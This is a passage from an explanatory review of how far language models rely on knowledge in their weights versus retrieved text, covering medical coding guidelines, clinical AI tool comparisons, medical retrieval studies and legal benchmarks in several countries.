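The guidelines are the better test of convention. Suppose a doctor's final note reads "probable pneumonia". Under the American guidelines, if the patient was admitted to hospital, the coder records pneumonia as if the diagnosis were certain. If the same patient visited a clinic and went home, the coder must record the symptoms, such as cough and fever, instead of pneumonia. The inpatient rule doesn't apply to HIV and COVID-19, which must be confirmed before they are coded. A model couldn't work out these rules from medical knowledge alone. A tester can change only the setting and see whether the model's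 code changes.

### One hospital stay, coded by hand

Suppose a hospital admits a man for acute on chronic systolic heart failure, meaning a long-standing weakness in his heart's pumping has suddenly worsened. He also has high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and stage 4 chronic kidney disease. His doctor lists the four conditions but doesn't write whether any of them caused another.

| Condition in the notes | Code looked up by itself | Code under the guidelines |
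|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | I10 | I13.0 |
| Heart failure | I50.23 | I50.23 |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.9 | E11.22 |
| Kidney disease, stage 4 | N18.4 | N18.4 |

Each of the four codes in the middle column matches its condition, but two are wrong under the American guidelines. The guidelines presume that high blood pressure is connected with heart failure and with chronic kidney disease unless the doctor writes otherwise, so the coder replaces I10 with I13.0, a single code for hypertensive heart and kidney disease with heart failure. The guidelines make the same presumption about diabetes and kidney disease, so E11.9, diabetes without complications, becomes E11.22.

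The combined codes still need the specific ones alongside them. I13.0 needs an additional code for the type of heart failure, and both I13.0 and E11.22 need N18.4 for the stage of the kidney disease. I13.0 comes first, ahead of the heart failure code I50.23, even though heart failure brought the man to hospital, and N18.4 has to follow both I13.0 and E11.22. A correct list is I13.0, I50.23, E11.22, N18.4.

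Running a model on this case with different prompts would show which knowledge is in its weights and which it needs from the prompt. The first prompt contains only the notes, the second adds the relevant part of the code list, and the third also adds the guidelines for these chapters. A model that produces the middle column until the prompt includes the guidelines knows the codes but not the convention. One that produces the right-hand column in the first run has both in its weights.

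In the fourth run, the tester edits the guidelines so that coders may connect two conditions only when the doctor does so explicitly. A model that uses the edited text should now return to the answer in the middle column, and one that still answers I13.0 is relying on what it learned in training. Hospitals face the same situation whenever a new edition of the guidelines reverses an old rule.

The tester can also change the notes. If the doctor adds that the heart failure is unrelated to the high blood pressure, I12.9, which combines high blood pressure with kidney disease alone, replaces I13.0. I50.23 is then listed first as the reason for admission. A model that has learned to write I13.0 whenever the three conditions appear together would still write it despite the added sentence.

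### Following many rules at once

This short case involves at least six decisions: two presumed connections, two additional codes and two choices about order. If a model gets each decision right 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole list right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). With twenty decisions, that drops to 36%. A model can therefore score well on each rule and still produce a low share of lists that need no correction.

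The same arithmetic applies to real data from He and colleagues' software tasks. Each task had on average 8.5 applicable rules, and DeepSeek followed about 73% of them when the collected rules were available. If it had followed each rule independently with that probability, it would have satisfied every rule in about 7% of tasks. It actually satisfied every rule and passed the functional tests in 8.3%.

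If manuals behave like skills, putting the whole manual into the prompt is unlikely to fix this. Comprehensive skills barely helped in SkillsBench, and one extra template caused four files to end up in the wrong folder. A hospital would do better to give the model only the guidelines for the chapters relevant to the notes, and have it work through the rules one at a time.

An ordinary program can then check the rules that depend only on the codes, for example by rejecting a list that contains both I10 and I13.0 or one that puts N18.4 first. It can't check whether the doctor wrote somewhere in forty pages of notes that the heart failure had another cause.

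## Medicine: what models know and when retrieval helps

Coding rules are conventions, but most of what a doctor needs to know is public fact, and a large model should have much of it in its weights. Several companies nevertheless sell retrieval-based assistants to doctors. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and cites what it finds, and UpToDate Expert AI draws on UpToDate, a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. If retrieval adds much to what is already in a model's weights, these tools should outperform a general-purpose chatbot.

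### General-purpose models against clinical tools

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, found the opposite in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They reported a first comparison in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version in June 2026. The revised version tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against the two clinical tools in three stages.

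The first stage used 500 exam questions from MedQA. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria from physicians. The three general-purpose models marked the HealthBench answers, including their own, by majority vote. The third stage used 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's private version of GPT during their work. Three physicians from a group of twelve in the US scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

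The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' scores come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study.

| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Physicians' score, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
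| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude answered only three more of the 500 exam questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a much smaller gap than the one between Gemini and Claude. All twelve physicians, however, ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, although their scores for the same answer were usually within a point of each other.

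The physicians' scores say little about which system knew more medicine. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication and not knowledge. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions. When the researchers sorted the comments that physicians had left on low-scoring answers, they counted 55 complaints about incomplete content and only 20 about factual errors. (Leaving a comment was optional, so these counts are a rough guide.)

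### The dispute over the study

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the journal to demand a retraction and a public apology, and that UpToDate also criticised the study.

One objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the answers in training. The journal's reviewers had already raised this, and the researchers had added the hospital's questions in response. Those questions were unpublished, so leaked answers can't explain the third stage's results. The researchers also agreed with a reviewer that the physicians' scores should be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence has since reported that its model answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, compared with 99.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With scores this close to perfect,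 the exam can no longer distinguish the products, whether or not the answers leaked.

UpToDate rightly objected that nobody could reproduce the third stage, because the researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. Keeping the questions private stops them from leaking into future training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favoured one kind of system.

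OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and the institution required. He neither confirmed nor denied the request, and declined to comment further. The allegation matters because the paper suggests that hospitals develop their own models. But the scores came from twelve physicians who didn't know which system they were scoring, so the researchers' motive alone wouldn't change them.

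### A later study with the opposite result

Later that June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had physicians compare OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison used 620 questions that physicians had recently asked OpenEvidence, lightly reworded to protect privacy. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one in each pair on five criteria.

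The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished the survey. None of the authors works for the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin (+22.6 points for accuracy, compared with +33.8 among account holders).

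The accuracy ratings probably reflect answer length as well as accuracy. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. It scored −23.2 points for accuracy in those comparisons and +2.1 when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence was ahead even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

Each study took its questions from users of the kind of product that performed better in it. Clinicians may ask a chatbot and a literature search tool different things, and each product may suit the questions it usually gets. This can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies also used HealthBench and got opposite results there too. Language models marked answers against fixed criteria in one study, while physicians chose between two answers in the other. The studies also tested different versions of the systems.

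How the researchers collected the answers may also have affected the scores. The NYU team queried OpenEvidence by hand in a web browser, while Feng and colleagues used its programming interface to avoid the formatting damage that copying from a web page can cause. Damaged formatting would lower the score for clarity, the measure on which OpenEvidence did worst in the first study.

Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, reports that a different product, Doximity Ask, came first in a third comparison, a test called NOHARM with 1,100 clinical cases. OpenEvidence disputed that result too. Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. Retrieval may do little to prevent omissions if the model doesn't search for the missing information.

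None of these comparisons measures what retrieval adds. The products differ in the underlying model, the hidden instructions, the document collection and the style of the answers, and the makers of the clinical tools don't publish these details. Both the NYU team and Feng and colleagues also left web search on for the general-purpose models, so they were comparing one retrieval system with another. Their results don't show whether GPT-5.2 could have succeeded on its weights alone, or whether OpenEvidence succeeded because of its documents. To measure the effect of retrieval, a researcher has to run the same model with and without retrieved passages.

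### The same model with and without passages

Early tests of retrieval in medicine were encouraging. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues released MedRAG, a set of tools for medical retrieval, and tested 41 combinations of model, search method and document collection on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They reported that retrieval raised accuracy by 18% in the best case. Their models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, had less medical knowledge than current ones, so retrieval could help them more.

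*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Yale, examined each step of the process, and its results were less favourable. It tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions, with and without retrieval. Half came from patients, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the US licensing exam. For each question, the search system returned 16 passages from sources such as PubMed (a database of medical papers), clinical guidelines and textbooks.

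For each question, the researchers had a list of points that a good answer must contain. Eighteen medical experts checked every passage against every point, identified the passages the models had cited, and judged whether each statement in the answers was true. Their work produced 80,502 annotations but covered only 200 questions.

- **Search.** Only 22% of the passages supported any essential point. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. The exam-style cases fared worse than the patients' questions, because their many details about the patient misled the search.
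- **Selection.** GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited just over a quarter. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.
- **Answers.** Without retrieval, 68% of GPT-4o's answers contained no factual error. With retrieval, 62% did. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.

GPT-4o's six-point drop is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance if retrieval changed the verdict on more than about 37 answers, counting changes in both directions. The experts also agreed only moderately about what counted as a factual error. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of retrieval didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

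The breakdown by essential point shows when passages were useful. Where a passage supported a point and the model cited it, retrieval raised the share of such points in GPT-4o's answers from 68.2% to 71.7% and in Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. Where no passage supported the point, the share fell from 64.2% to 62.1% for GPT-4o and from 51.3% to 44.8% for Llama. The irrelevant passages seem to have kept the models from mentioning things they knew, much as irrelevant text did in EchoQA. (The first group partly selects the cases where retrieval succeeded, so it flatters the method a little.)

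A citation was also poor evidence of where a statement came from. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when it cited one that supported no essential point. Some passages in the second group may have supported a minor point, but in many cases the model probably drew the fact from its weights and attached a source to it. Llama also cited sources that weren't among the passages, and the researchers couldn't find 77% of these anywhere.

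### Filtering the passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. They trained a small model on the experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages, and they had the answering model write a first answer, which they used as the search query. The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of exam questions, with 16 passages for each question before filtering.

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filtered passages and rewritten query |
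|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0 | 58.3 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 20.6 |

With the best number of passages for each question set, the repaired version of retrieval scored 12.0 points higher than no retrieval on MedMCQA and 8.2 points higher on MedXpertQA. Ordinary retrieval with 32 passages already gained 9.2 points on MedMCQA, so MedQA is better evidence that the repairs help. On MedQA, ordinary retrieval lowered the score however many passages the model received, while the repaired version raised it by nine points.

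Retrieval improved GPT-4o's score by at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It didn't help on the other three sets, where the model scored between 86% and 93% without it. These gains are somewhat larger than a hospital could expect, because the best number of passages was chosen after the results were known.

Using the model's first answer as a query also makes the search depend on what is in the weights. If that answer names the right disease, the search will target passages about it, but a wrong answer may bring back passages that support the mistake. The gains in the table suggest that the first answer is more often right than wrong in exam questions. Misleading searches are more likely when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

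### Why other studies disagree

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. They varied the search method and drew passages from four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and a site where doctors reply to patients. They conclude that retrieval usually changes results by only one or two points, and that the choice of model matters much more.

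That summary fits the seven sets with free-text answers, where the best collection raised the average score by at most 1.2 points. But those answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. An answer with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the correct one, so the score might barely change when retrieval corrects or introduces an error.

On multiple-choice questions, the effects were larger and mostly harmful. Depending on the collection, average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 68.6–72.3% for Mistral-7B and from 82.8% to 77.3–80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some results are hard to explain. On MedQA, textbooks lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 89.1% to 81.1%, while Yahoo Answers raised it to 91.7%. Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be the better source of medical information, so something else, such as the format of the passages, may have affected these scores.

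Retrieval clearly helped on one set, BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from PubMed papers. Llama-3.1-8B's score for shared wording rose from 21.7 to 27.4 when it received abstracts from PubMed, the collection that contained the answers. The other three collections changed the score by less than two points.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether models can use good passages they are given. They picked 100 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information. The table gives accuracy with passages found by keyword search.

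| Model | No passages | Relevant passages | The same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The passages supplied information Llama lacked, but they didn't help Qwen, a model of about the same size. With unrelated documents mixed in, both models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing. They may have answered "maybe" whenever the documents seemed inconclusive, in which case the instructions partly caused the low scores. With only 100 questions, small differences mean little, but a fall of 40 points is far too large to be chance.

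Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, found that retrieval raised accuracy on MedQA from 55.5% to 60.5%, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. They used Llama3-Med42-8B, a small model with extra medical training, and a collection of medical textbooks. Their system rewrote each case as a short textbook-style query, retrieved up to 150 passages, ranked them again with a second model and kept the best six.

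But when the same model reasoned step by step without passages, it reached 59.7%. The best retrieval system with reasoning added scored 60.3%, which was not significantly different from reasoning alone. Passages and reasoning may have corrected the answers to different questions, but the similar totals suggest that the model already held much of what the textbooks supplied. This would fit what Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia facts. Retrieval still had the advantage of taking about a quarter of the computing time.

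The gain also depended on using passages that followed the textbooks' sections and never broke off mid-sentence. In preliminary tests, retrieving fixed-length passages worked about as well as retrieving nothing.

Three differences explain much of the disagreement between these studies:

- **The model.** Med42 got nearly half the questions wrong when it had to answer at once, so it had room to improve. GPT-4o had little room on MedQA, and extra text mostly gave it something to be distracted by. Comparing scores across studies is risky, however. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% on MedQA in the Yale-led study and 83.8% in the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, so their test conditions must have differed in ways that matter more than retrieval.
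- **The collection and the search.** Sultana and colleagues gave their model six passages chosen from textbooks that cover the exam's subjects. Kim and colleagues gave theirs 16 from a broad mix, most of them irrelevant.
- **The question.** A question about what one paper found needs that paper. An exam case mostly needs reasoning about common diseases, which a passage can't do for the model.

The search tool may account for part of the Yale-led study's poor result. Kim and colleagues chose MedCPT, a search model trained on PubMed, because it was the most common choice in earlier medical studies. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested MedCPT and other search tools on British public health guidance. MedCPT placed the right passage among its first ten results 63% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary keyword search and 98% for the best general search model. This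 comparison is probably unfair to MedCPT, which has separate components for questions and documents, because Feldman and colleagues appear to have used the question component for both. But Nourbakhsh and colleagues used both components and also found MedCPT no better overall than keyword search.

All the models in these tests with and without retrieval are old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Med42 date from 2024, and Gemma 3, which Sultana and colleagues also tested, dates from early 2025. Newer models are probably better at ignoring irrelevant passages, so those passages may now do less harm. The possible benefit of retrieval on exam questions has also shrunk, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's knowledge graph didn't measurably help GPT-5.2 on MedQA.

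### New drugs and revised guidelines

Retrieval should matter more for knowledge that is new, rare or private than for the established medicine that exams test, but far fewer researchers have measured this.

New drugs are the most obvious gap in models' medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families all did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. The models in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test did much better, but they could guess many of the answers from the drugs' names. A fairer test would use questions about the dose for a patient with kidney failure, or about a dangerous interaction, first closed-book and then with the drug's official label in the prompt. Wrong guesses about these facts are also more likely to harm a patient.

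Guidelines are harder to test because the weights may contain an old answer but not the new one. In 2024, for example, a US government advisory panel lowered its recommended starting age for routine mammograms from 50 to 40. If a model was trained after the change, its training data probably included both ages, and a question that doesn't mention a date does little to make the newer one more likely.

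The best measurements on official guidance come from PubHealthBench, a set of 7,929 questions based on 687 UK government documents. GPT-4.5, given no documents, answered 92.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 88% for people. No model in the original study scored above 75% when the answer options were removed. Models evidently know much of this guidance, though the answer options help them here too.

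Feldman and colleagues added retrieval to this test, which substantially raised multiple-choice accuracy. Small open models given retrieved passages matched or beat larger models without them. The search worked far better than in the Yale-led study. Combining keyword search with the best search model put the right passage among the first ten results 99% of the time.

These conditions were favourable because a language model had written each question from a single passage, so the collection always contained the answer, often in similar words. A nurse's question may use different terms or have no answer in the guidance. The test also used one fixed collection, so it doesn't show what happens when the guidance changes.

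A hospital could test whether a model's knowledge is out of date by asking it about recently reversed recommendations. It would ask about each one first closed-book, then with the new guideline in the prompt, and then with both the old and new editions, as a careless search might return them. A model that gives the old answer in the first run and the new one in the second needs retrieval. If it returns to the old answer in the third run, the hospital has to remove outdated editions from its collection.

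### Rare diseases, hospital protocols and patient records

The evidence on rare diseases is mostly indirect. Gemini 3 Pro had trouble recalling facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, and a disease with a few hundred known patients may have less text about it than any of those pages. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that retrieval may be more useful for highly specialised facts than for common health questions, but they didn't analyse the two separately. The gains on MedXpertQA are consistent with this, although a hard question isn't necessarily about a rare disease.

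Retrieval also depends on having the right search terms. If a doctor asks about a rare disease by name, a search of PubMed may find a case report with the missing fact. But if the doctor describes only the symptoms, the model has to identify the disease as a possibility before it can search for it by name, so some knowledge of the disease must already be in its weights.

Hospital protocols are a simpler case, because they are private, so they have to come from the prompt. The closest test is Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's, which used invented facts. The models passed it easily once they could look the facts up. Real protocols will be harder, because a hospital's files contain old editions, exceptions and rules for other wards that look much like the right protocol.

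A model cannot learn a patient's record from public text, and product comparisons hardly test how well systems use patient records. In the study by Feng and colleagues, half of the questions sampled from OpenEvidence included details about a patient, but only those the physician had typed, so the systems never had to find an important result among years of notes.

A single clinical question can draw on several of these sources. Suppose a doctor asks whether a woman with diabetes can keep taking metformin before a scan that uses iodine-based contrast. Any large model has in its weights the textbook fact that metformin is risky when the kidneys are failing. The hospital's rule on stopping the drug before a scan is in its protocol. The woman's kidney function is in her record, and it may have changed since last week.

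Without the last two, a model can still write a fluent, accurate paragraph about metformin, and a physician scoring it for correctness might give it full marks. A tester can check that a system uses the record by changing her filtration rate, the usual measure of kidney function, from 55 to 25 and asking again. The answer has to change, because US labelling rules out metformin below 30. If the tester deletes the result, the system should ask for it.

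## Law: what models remember, and what they must be shown

A legal rule applies only in the jurisdiction that made it and only while it is in force, whereas metformin carries the same risks in every country. In a case that Thailand's Supreme Court decided in 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed her old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The sister lost because the relevant section did not list siblings among the relatives who could claim. The 2015 version of the section includes them. A model that tells the sister she can claim is therefore wrong about her case, even though its answer matches current Thai law.

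A legal answer has to fit the right jurisdiction and date, and it needs a citation that a lawyer can look up. It often needs the exact wording too, since this claim depended on a list of relatives. In 2023, a New York federal judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases a chatbot had invented (de Martim, 2026, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*).

### Thai cases with and without the statutes

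*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) builds a test from 1,670 Thai court cases, including the sister's. Each item gives the facts and the date of the decision, and asks for a verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. For a public ranking, 33 models answered 500 items that the researchers keep secret. The models worked from memory, then with a tool that searches the sections in force on the date of the decision, and then with a prompt that included the sections the court had applied.

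Three language models mark each answer from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, and the median mark is the final score. An answer with the wrong verdict can earn at most 4 points, while one with the right verdict can earn anything from 0 to 10, depending on its reasoning.

| Model | From memory | With search tool | Court's sections supplied | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
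| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0.0 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |

The context gap is 0.64 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.59 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable 5.1 did better from memory than DeepSeek did with the court's sections in its prompt. The strongest models evidently hold a lot of Thai law in their weights, although Thai statutes must be a tiny share of their training text.

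Some of this may be memory of the cases themselves. The test items are secret, but the court decisions behind them are public, and a model that has learned a decision can answer without knowing the statute. The marking may also favour models related to the three judges, which are a Claude, a Gemini and a GPT model. Models from the same three companies take the top seven places. The group had compared such judges with human bar examiners in earlier work, but that doesn't rule out this bias.

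A score of 3 or 4 shows little knowledge of the law, because an answer earns 2 to 5 points if it reaches the court's verdict, perhaps by luck, and gives some usable reasoning. Most open-weight models named from memory almost none of the sections the court had relied on.

A model given the sections in its prompt doesn't need to recall them, but it must still apply them correctly. With the sections supplied, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72–92% of their answers, and open-weight models in 39–79%.

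### Why a search tool lowered some scores

Twenty-seven of the 33 models scored higher with the search tool than from memory, by up to 2.6 points. The other six lost between 0.08 and 0.31 points. Four of them, including Qwen3-8B and OpenThai 2.0 Legal, never ran a search, so the tool only took up room in their prompts. Typhoon-S searched in about a third of cases. Pathumma searched 2.8 times per case and still lost 0.25 points. The researchers say this was because it couldn't use the text it found.

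Thai statutes can help such models, though these scores alone don't show it. Qwen3-8B gained 1.40 points when the prompt already contained the court's sections. Anyone testing a retrieval system should therefore record how often the model searches. But more searching doesn't always raise the score. Gemini 4 Hydrogen made 45.5 searches per case and scored 7.53, while Gemini 4 Argon made 7.6 and scored 7.54.

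### What legal post-training added

Nine of the 33 models had further training on Thai or legal text, which added little law to their weights. Three of the nine scored about half a point higher from memory than the model Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared them with, and the other six scored no higher.

The training had larger effects on how the models used text. Answering from memory, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 0.17 points lower than the original. But it searched more often (16.1 times per case, up from 10.3), and it scored 0.63 points higher with the search tool and 0.59 higher with the sections supplied. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, by contrast, never searched, while the model it came from searched 2.9 times per case. The legal version scored 0.58 points lower with the tool and 0.86 lower with the sections supplied. All the models received the same prompt,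 so a model tuned for a different style of prompt might do better than it did here.

A law firm that wants a specialised model should therefore check that the extra training hasn't damaged the model's ability to search and to read a statute. A closed-book exam wouldn't reveal the damage, since OpenThai 2.0 Legal, answering from memory, scored within 0.05 points of its base model.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

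Multiple-choice exams make models look better at law than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without search or documents. On 305 four-option questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 737 questions requiring written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1.

The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks. A written answer's score depends mostly on how well its factual claims match those in an expert's reference answer, so a sound answer that makes different points loses marks. A score of 0.45 doesn't mean 45% of the answers were right. A legal expert and two students rated a sample of answers from all 15 models and considered 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, while an automatic judge had put that share at 8.8%. The models' ranking is more reliable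 than their absolute scores, since models that did well on the multiple-choice questions nearly always did well on the written ones too.

Models did worst on exact facts. They averaged 0.24 on questions about which judge had decided a case, compared with 0.51 on questions about the difference between two legal concepts. Four of the ten hardest questions asked for article numbers in one 2022 law on conciliation. A model may have learned from many texts what conciliation is, but few of those texts would mention which article sets out a conciliator's duties.

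Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. When models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weak evidence that a legal answer is right.

### Citations and quotations from memory

Manrique and colleagues also had a language model check 5,140 citations of Colombian law in the written answers. It judged that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that didn't exist. Software that only checks whether each cited provision exists would therefore miss nearly all of the errors. The share judged correct ranged from 23.1% for an Nvidia model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4, which was also the judge.

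The Thai results follow the same pattern. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while the worst model invented 53% of the sections it cited. Even the best commercial models matched the court's list of sections only moderately well, scoring up to 0.60 out of 1. The strongest models now rarely invent statutes, but a lawyer still has to check that the sections they cite are the right ones for the case.

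Models recall court decisions less reliably than statutes. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write essays on 21 bar exam questions. A law graduate checked every source the models mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were hallucinated, meaning the precedent didn't exist or didn't contain what the model quoted. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were hallucinated. Frequency probably explains much of this difference, because textbooks and judgments repeat an article of the civil code far more often than they discuss a typical precedent.

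These rates mostly reflect one old model, o3, which produced 539 of the 676 false mentions (80%) by the study's counts. It also cited far more sources than the other two models, so it had more chances to be wrong.

Adding the relevant statutes to a prompt that already contained sample answers lowered the share of false mentions from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3 and from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude. Claude's average mark rose from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but the other two models gained only about a point. The experts still complained nearly as often that answers applied the law poorly to the facts.

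A model most needs the text in its prompt when it has to reproduce exact wording. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to argue from Canadian federal statutes, always with the relevant act in the prompt. They then asked the original and fine-tuned models 195 questions about acts that the training hadn't covered, with and without the act in the prompt. Software checked every quotation in the answers against the act.

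| | Quotations, act supplied | Not found in the act | Quotations, act withheld | Not found in the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57 | 21.1% | 184 | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 344 | 19.5% | 273 | 83.2% |

With the act in the prompt, fine-tuning made the model quote six times as often but hardly changed the share of faulty quotations. Without the act, the fine-tuned model kept quoting and made up most of the wording. The original model quoted more often without the act than with it. Larger models would do better, but quoting in an answer is clearly no sign that the model has the text. A tester can check this by withholding the statute and counting the quotation marks.

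### Contracts that depart from the standard

Most of these failures happen because the weights contain too little information, but with contracts, the weights can bias a model too strongly toward typical terms. Commercial contracts follow templates, so a model trained on thousands of them can predict what a new one probably contains.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, measured this by hiding one clause in each of three real contracts and asking readers how a dispute over that clause should end. Six models chose the right answer from four options 88% of the time, and lawyers 59%. Given only the contract's title, the models still scored 68%. Having the text didn't improve their accuracy on an agreement between a law firm and an injured worker, which evidently followed the usual pattern. On a booking agent's contract with a musician, their accuracy fell from over 90% with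 the text to barely above chance without it.

A larger test used 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 and 2026. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, and 59.8% of the time when it reversed the default. All six models missed the same five contracts, including a licence that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the owner.

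The second figure is uncertain because a language model decided which clauses were unusual, and the overall accuracy implies there were only about 22 of them. The figure still shows that the models were using the contract, because a model that recited the standard term would have scored close to zero on these clauses.

The experiment hid the unusual clause, so it doesn't show that models misread such a clause when it is in the prompt. The audit of cancer trials by Windisch and colleagues suggests that they would usually follow a plain statement. But something similar could easily happen in practice if a search system returns a few passages from a 90-page contract and misses the unusual clause. The model will probably fill the gap with the standard term, and the answer will look right to a lawyer who knows that term too.

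Visible text can also mislead a model about the missing part. In a dispute over unwanted bottles, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either current market prices or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the buyer had to pay but never chose the right price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price printed in the contract's first section.

### Why similarity search misses changes in the law

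Many search systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This finds text on the same subject, but it may not distinguish between two versions of a legal provision, because they nearly always cover the same subject.

De Martim gives an example from Brazil. Article 6 of the constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing to the list in 2000. If someone asks whether the constitution recognised a right to housing in 1999, the answer is no. But the versions of Article 6 share most of their words, so their embeddings are close together, and the later ones may even match the question best because they contain the word "housing".

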